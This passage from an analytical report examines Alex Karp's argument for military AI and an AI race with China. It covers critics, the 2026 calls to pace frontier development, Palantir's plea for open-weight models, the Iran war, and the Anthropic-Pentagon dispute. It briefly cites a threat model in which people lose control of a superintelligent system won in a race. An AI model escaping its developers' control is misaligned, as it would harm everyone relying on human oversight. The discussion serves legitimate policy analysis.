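Afina and Hartung largely take the race for granted and argue about what to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the premise, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He calls this fiction dangerous because China might start racing if it comes to believe that America already is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) adopt his conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

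One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors sets out much of the evidence in the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, aims mainly to spread AI through the economy. It doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. The article also quotes Karp as an example of American race talk and notes that Palantir won large military contracts in the same period.

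Transformer acknowledges that some Chinese companies say they want AGI, but says they invest far less than American companies. That gap may partly reflect a shortage of chips and capital, though, and companies held back by such shortages could still be racing to build AGI.

More importantly for Karp's case, this evidence concerns superintelligence, while his essay is about weapons. A government can ignore AGI and still buy targeting software. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI equipment contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and target-recognition software, and the researchers estimated that the military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is in the same range as the Pentagon's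 requests, which Transformer puts at about $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for intelligence work. Llama is an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which means anyone can download and modify it.

The contracts show that China is developing military AI, as Karp says. They don't establish that it would do so whatever the United States did, because the United States has been developing military AI throughout the same period. Some evidence suggests that Chinese officers respond to American progress. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military writers consistently treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the Google laboratory DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, although a private company built it.

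Scholars have also questioned the term "arms race". Abiri lists half a dozen academic critiques, including Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021). Scharre argued that countries were spending too little on military AI to meet the usual definition of an arms race, and Karp's complaint to the senators about the Pentagon's small AI budget tends to support this. But Scharre worried that competition would tempt armies to field systems before testing them properly, so a country can suffer some of the harms of an arms race even if its spending doesn't meet the definition.

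Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in racing to superintelligence. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might start a war, because AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis and because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Third, people might lose control of the winning system, in which case the country that built it would gain nothing. They consider the counterargument that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. They reply that the country must also want to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend.

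The danger of losing control of AI bears only indirectly on something like the Maven Smart System, which can find a tank but isn't capable of escaping its owners' control. The danger of war applies more directly, because software that shortens the time between seeing a target and striking it also gives a commander less time to discover a mistake.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023 the best-known demand for a pause came from a non-profit, but by 2026 people inside the AI companies were asking for something similar. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing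 harm can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public by that night. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had come out against slowing down two days earlier. Sceptics doubted that the agreement would change much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about commercial races but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Later that month, the blogger rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, pointed out that the companies had kept releasing stronger models.

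Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejected the warnings altogether, dismissing "AI doomerism" as a Silicon Valley science-fiction fantasy (Bolt, 2026, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*). He went further than Karp, who in 2023 called concerns about poorly understood AI "not unjustified". Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, reported that Sankar blamed what he saw as needless panic on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Tracing a fear to a movement doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, and Amodei was describing what he saw happening at his own company and its competitors.

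On China, Amodei is closer to Palantir than this quarrel suggests. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes principles for legislation, calls a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland, who quotes the passage, would rather pause research soon to show China that America is serious, then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

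Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar idea for companies. One company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and start again if no one followed. Karp's phrase "they will proceed" is a poor answer to this plan, which already allows for that. Irving admits that in practice the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were really following.

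### When holding back makes sense

An example made up for this report shows where Karp and these critics disagree. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and every outcome has a value for each country.

| Outcome | Ordering A | Ordering B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In ordering A, racing is better whatever the rival does, so a country with these preferences gains nothing by working out what its rival will do. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races.

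Ordering B changes only the top two numbers, so that the country would rather nobody built the weapons than have them alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds. The country should race if the chance is 50 per cent and hold back if it is 80 per cent.

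If the country can spot cheating early and resume racing, as in the kind of pause Irving describes, holding back alone is worth more, say 1 instead of 0. In ordering B, this lowers the threshold for holding back from two-thirds to one-half. In ordering A, racing is still better whatever the rival does, and early warning would help only if it came with a penalty large enough to make racing alone unattractive.

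Karp has at different times spoken as if he held each ordering. In 2023 he told senators that America should seize its lead whatever its adversaries did, which fits ordering A. More recently he said he would favour a complete pause if there were no adversaries, a remark that Sina Finance's *Palantir CEO称暂停AI如同让对手获胜* (2026) also carried. This suggests ordering B but doesn't prove it, because having no adversaries is different from having adversaries who keep an agreement. If he does hold ordering B, he and the advocates of a negotiated slowdown disagree mainly about *p*, and the practical question is how adversaries could verify that each was keeping its word.

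Inspection is easier for some kinds of AI than for others. Training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle find and count, much as Oppenheimer's colleagues planned to monitor uranium mines and enrichment plants. Rendall and colleagues expect this to get harder as better algorithms let people do the same work on ordinary hardware. With targeting software, inspectors already have very little to count. An army can copy the software in minutes, and an update may be enough to let a drone that waited for a person's approval during an inspection act without it.

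## Critics of the alliance between Silicon Valley and the military

Because inspectors could learn little from targeting software, the public has to rely heavily on the companies that write it and the armies that use it. Many of Karp's critics trust neither, and they would object to the partnership he wants even if China were racing as he describes.

### Self-interest

The day after the 2023 essay appeared, Meyer told Fortune's readers to "beware the power of self-interest" in people who want closer links between the military and the technology sector. Later critics were blunter. Laleh Khalili, an academic writing in the London Review of Books in 2025, said that Karp and Zamiska's book effectively serves as a "sales brochure". Karpf (2026), in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat*, called it a "recruitment brochure" whose thesis is that Palantir loves big Pentagon contracts. Donald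 Moynihan, a political scientist quoted by Common Dreams, makes the more useful argument that Palantir profits more from an AI arms race than from AI regulation, and more from a world "where we blow a lot of stuff up" than from one where diplomacy works.

In the essay, Karp disclosed his stake and defended it, writing that Palantir's interests and those of its country are "fundamentally aligned". As an example, he said the company had no business in Russia to abandon when Russia invaded Ukraine.

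Palantir has prospered since then. Its revenue was about $2.2 billion in 2023, and it forecasts nearly four times that for 2026. Governments paid it almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2023. In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years. But we would expect this growth whether the software was serving the country well or Palantir was simply good at selling it. Companies are buying eagerly too. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers were signing initial deals of $80 million to $96 million within months, so not all of Palantir's sales depend on fear of war.

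The military's interests may conflict with those of its software suppliers. In 2016 Palantir successfully sued the Army over its plan to develop its own data-analysis system instead of using commercial software. Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who worked in the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, thought such lawsuits useful because they forced the department to rethink how it buys technology. Khalili worries more about what happens after the sale. Under a subscription, the supplier keeps control of the software, collects payments indefinitely and can switch the product off. An army might reasonably accept this in return for better software, but it wants to be able to leave, while the supplier wants to keep it as a customer.

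Khalili also gives history that supports Karp's case. DuPont began making gunpowder for the Army in 1802, at Thomas Jefferson's urging, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war in the Second World War, thought a capitalist country could not fight a war unless it let companies profit from the work. So profit alone doesn't distinguish the partnership Karp wants from the one he admires.

A motive does not refute an argument, either. An umbrella seller may be right that it is about to rain, and anyone can look at the sky. His interest matters when listeners have to take his word for it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a disinterested expert would warn of a threat 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A listener who started at even odds should be 90 per cent sure of the threat after hearing the warning. If a contractor would give the warning 90 per cent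 of the time when the threat was real and 80 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the same listener should be only about 53 per cent sure.

This discount applies most to Karp's largely unsupported claim that adversaries "will proceed". Meyer acknowledged in 2023 that China's military progress might justify closer ties, but added that "the knockout evidence isn't public". Some good evidence was public, including the Georgetown study of Chinese military contracts, so the discount applies mainly to Karp's further claim that China would continue if America held back.

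Meyer also warned that technology companies tied to the US military would be in an awkward position if allies came to distrust the United States. This has partly happened to Palantir. In Bloomberg's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Talks Defense Tech Adoption* (2026), the interviewer noted that the French government had decided to end its relationship with the company, partly to strengthen French suppliers. Sankar replied that the Germans had examined the software and found no back doors. He said he didn't begrudge countries spending money on their own companies, but he also complained of a "campaign of lies and rumors".

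### The plea for open models

A dispute in July 2026 tested the claim of aligned interests more directly. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was considering a ban on such Chinese models. On July 24, Palantir joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in a public letter. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the signatories urged the United States to build a "strong, open ecosystem" of its own and avoid "premature restrictions". Karp made a similar case on television three days later.

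It is a little unclear, perhaps deliberately, whether the plea covered Chinese models. The letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, and Karp mentioned neither in the remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*. But the models the administration was considering banning were Chinese, so a general plea to leave open models alone would have protected them.

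Palantir also offers Chinese models to its customers. In November 2026, Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, a list of the models available through AIP, included Kimi K3 and several versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. This doesn't mean that Chinese models help choose targets for the Pentagon. For US agencies, NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promotes combining Palantir's software with Nemotron, an American open model. Still, ten days before the letter, Sankar had told Bloomberg that Chinese open models were mostly "stolen American IP" and a threat to American prosperity. He said he was less worried about them for the moment than about America failing to turn AI into economic value.

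Karp's stated reasons were mostly commercial. He said that open models suited Palantir's customers and sometimes performed better than the leading closed ones. He also said that many customers were "enraged" at paying for AI without getting enough value. Palantir sells software that connects models to a customer's data, so it gains when models are cheap and easy to swap. Forlini argues that everyone who argued against a ban had some business interest.

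Palantir's position can be defended on national grounds. James Marks, a retired general, argued in Fortune (2026) that open-weight systems give armed forces real operational control, and that the United States shouldn't surrender the advantage of championing them to China. Amodei opposed a ban too, but he disputed the letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. Senator Cotton's office was more alarmed about Chinese models, and called a Kimi-based agent from the coding company Cursor "especially concerning" because large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software.

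Whoever is right, the plea is hard to reconcile with Karp and Zamiska's hope that America and its allies will "retain exclusive control" of the best battlefield AI. Once a company publishes a model's weights, a Chinese officer can download them as easily as an American one. Palantir could rightly answer that battlefield software contains much more than a general model, but the more those other parts matter, the less the race to build better models can decide which army wins.

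### Accountability and the war with Iran

Writing for an advocacy group hostile to Karp, Dardari (2026) states in *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend* that American forces used the Maven Smart System on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Gioino (2026) reports in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that the Pentagon confirmed Anthropic's Claude had been key to its preparations for the strikes.

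US Central Command said its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets well before the war, so we can't tell from this rate how long anyone spent checking each one. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, said AI tools were doing in seconds what used to take hours or days. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

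On the first day of the war, a missile also hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said well over 100 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found that American forces were responsible and that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base. That account doesn't establish what part, if any, the Maven Smart System played, so the deaths aren't proof that AI failed.

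The strike does show how human review can miss an error. An analyst who checks a target against the same outdated record will reach the same wrong conclusion, and good software may only help the analyst reach it sooner. The software could also prevent such a mistake by showing the old record beside recent satellite images, which is the kind of use Palantir says it is built for. To find out what role the software played, an investigator would need to know what the analysts saw on their screens, who approved the strike and how long they took.

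Two weeks into the war, Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*, complained that the government was building such tools into the armed forces and the police with "weak oversight" and little public debate. They want Palantir to prove that its products work, and the government to treat it as a vendor with no right to shape the defence budget or foreign policy. They also fear that presidents will go to war more readily if AI lets the United States fight with fewer American casualties. Their article is careless in places. It puts Elon Musk's donations to the 2024 Trump campaign at "tens of billions of dollars", roughly a hundred times too high, though their demand for independent testing doesn't depend on that figure.

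Critics quote Karp's answer from an interview with The New York Times: "I want less war." He thinks adversaries who are not frightened of America will attack it. That may be a good reply to someone who wants to disarm, but it doesn't address the critics' concern about wars that America starts. The United States and Israel struck first in this war. A single war can't show that AI made the decision to strike easier, and AI may have had nothing to do with that decision.

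Abou-Elias and Hartung are just as concerned about the software's domestic use. They cite a $1 billion contract with the Department of Homeland Security, the parent agency of ICE. Karp argues that critics of ICE should be "protesting for more Palantir" because the product requires its users to respect the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Software can record who looked at which file and why much better than a paper archive can, but those records restrain an agency only if a judge, an inspector or a legislator can see and act on them.

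In May 2025, NPR reported on an open letter in which 13 former Palantir employees accused the company of abandoning its founding commitments to civil liberties and helping to normalise authoritarianism. The signatories were few compared with Palantir's workforce of about 4,000, but they knew the company from the inside. It would also be unfair to accuse them of objecting to defence work as such, since they had joined a company already famous for it.

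### Who decides how the military uses AI

By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had contracts with the Pentagon, each with some restrictions on use. The Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for "all lawful purposes". Amodei said Anthropic could not accept this "in good conscience". The company wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. The Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from government contracts, and Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). OpenAI meanwhile reached an agreement for classified work.

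Karp sided mostly with the Pentagon. He told Mathews there was "never a sense" that the department would use the products for domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had been using Claude through Palantir, so he was in a good position to know. But his position was also awkward because, as Gioino points out, losing Claude would have forced Palantir to rework its platform in the middle of its contracts. His warning that defiant companies risked nationalisation was therefore advice that would also have protected Palantir's supply. He said Palantir would probably add other models, but it evidently didn't drop Anthropic altogether, since the November list still included Claude Opus 5.5.

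A more careful defence of the government's side comes from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm at whose conference Karp gave his warning. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) imagines that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. The company offers President Truman a bomb with a switch that disarms it over populated areas, but keeps its own arsenal, on which it can disable the switches. Torenberg admits that it isn't obvious what Truman should do, or that the American government will always be the most responsible steward of a new technology. But he argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes, critics have to explain why anyone other than the government deserves to control it. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in this debate because it has funded Anduril, which makes military drones.

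This uses the Oppenheimer comparison better than Karp does in one respect, because it separates building a weapon from deciding how to use it. Few people would want a chief executive to overrule an elected president on whether to fight a war. The analogy fits the actual dispute less well, because Truman has one possible supplier in the story, while the Pentagon could turn to at least three others, and did. McBombalds also withholds the bomb's main military use, whereas Anthropic had supplied Claude for a wide range of military work and wanted two exceptions.

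Amodei also defended those exceptions by saying that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which a supplier is well placed to judge. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. An agency can lawfully buy scattered records of where people go and what they read, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes therefore gives people little protection from this kind of surveillance.

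The Pentagon's best reply is that it can't plan a war around permissions that a company might interpret differently halfway through. Khalili gives the example of Musk briefly cutting off Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellites in 2023. This objection is strong against a supplier that changes its terms or switches off a service during a battle, but weaker against limits both sides accept before the sale, since the government can read them and buy elsewhere. Punishing a company for refusing new terms also goes well beyond declining to buy from it.

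Open-weight models would let the Pentagon avoid the problem, as Marks suggests, because the supplier can't shut off a model once the Pentagon has it. They would also remove the supplier's check on military use, leaving the law as the main outside limit. Congress could settle much of this by legislating on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and anyone who thinks elected governments should decide ought to prefer legislation to a private negotiation between the Pentagon and a company.

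### What is left of the engineers' reluctance

Much has changed since Karp complained that engineers wouldn't work for the military. After the Maven protest, Google pledged in its AI principles not to build weapons or surveillance tools, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives justified the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI development, which is close to what Karp had been arguing. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A year later Sankar told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had "dismantled almost every hurdle" for technology companies, though his interviewer doubted that everyone would agree.

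Companies have changed more than their employees have. During Anthropic's dispute, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. But their objection was much narrower than the blanket one Google's employees made in 2018, and Anthropic had helped the Pentagon prepare for a war. Karp's description of the industry was reasonably fair in 2018 but dated by 2023, and by 2026 the companies were arguing mostly about the terms of military work.

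### The political vision

Palantir's 22-point summary drew harsher criticism in April 2026. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called it "one of the scariest things I have seen in a while" and a call for a world dominated by an authoritarian United States. He wants a future Democratic government to rein in "technofascist companies". The economist Yanis Varoufakis called the summary a "hideous ideology". Karpf, who studies digital politics, criticized its "gaudy techno-fascism" and read it as an appeal to President Trump. Two weeks earlier, Trump had praised Palantir on social media and included its stock ticker.

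The critics were reacting largely to the last points, in which Palantir describes some cultures as "regressive and harmful" and rejects a "vacant and hollow pluralism". Together with universal national service and a large role for the company in policing and war, these points amount to a strongly nationalist programme, though Karp calls himself a progressive. Calling it "fascism" goes further than the text supports, since Palantir doesn't propose to abolish elections or ban opposition parties. Moynihan more exactly describes a vision of the US government and its technology allies as dominant players "unconstrained by accountability", and the summary barely addresses who would check either of them.

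Greer (2025), in *Book Notes*, makes some of the most damaging criticism, although he shares Karp's aims. He agrees that Silicon Valley wastes brilliant people on trivial products and that the nation should be able to expect their loyalty. He wants America's technologists to become a governing class with a sense of national duty, as he believes the industrialists of the north-east were between about 1870 and 1930. Yet he found the book "by far the most disappointing" he had read that year.

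Greer argues that a governing class needs a political coalition, an economic base, and institutions and customs that hold its members together. The old industrialists built schools, endowed universities and intermarried. Karp and Zamiska call for a closer union of a "sector" and a "state", but Greer considers these abstractions and says "what must be fused are people". He complains that they never explain what gave earlier engineers their convictions, or how a culturally progressive industry full of immigrants might come to share them.

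He also says that the book refuses to take a positive stand on any meaningful issue, which is unfair to its first part. Karp and Zamiska clearly want AI weapons and a new Manhattan Project, and Palantir's later summary takes bold positions too. Greer makes a stronger criticism when he asks what the weapons are meant to defend. Karp and Zamiska insist that the country reassert its values and lament its loss of shared purpose, but they don't say what those values or that purpose should be. An engineer who accepted that she owed the country a debt would still not learn from them what to help build besides weapons, or when she had done enough.
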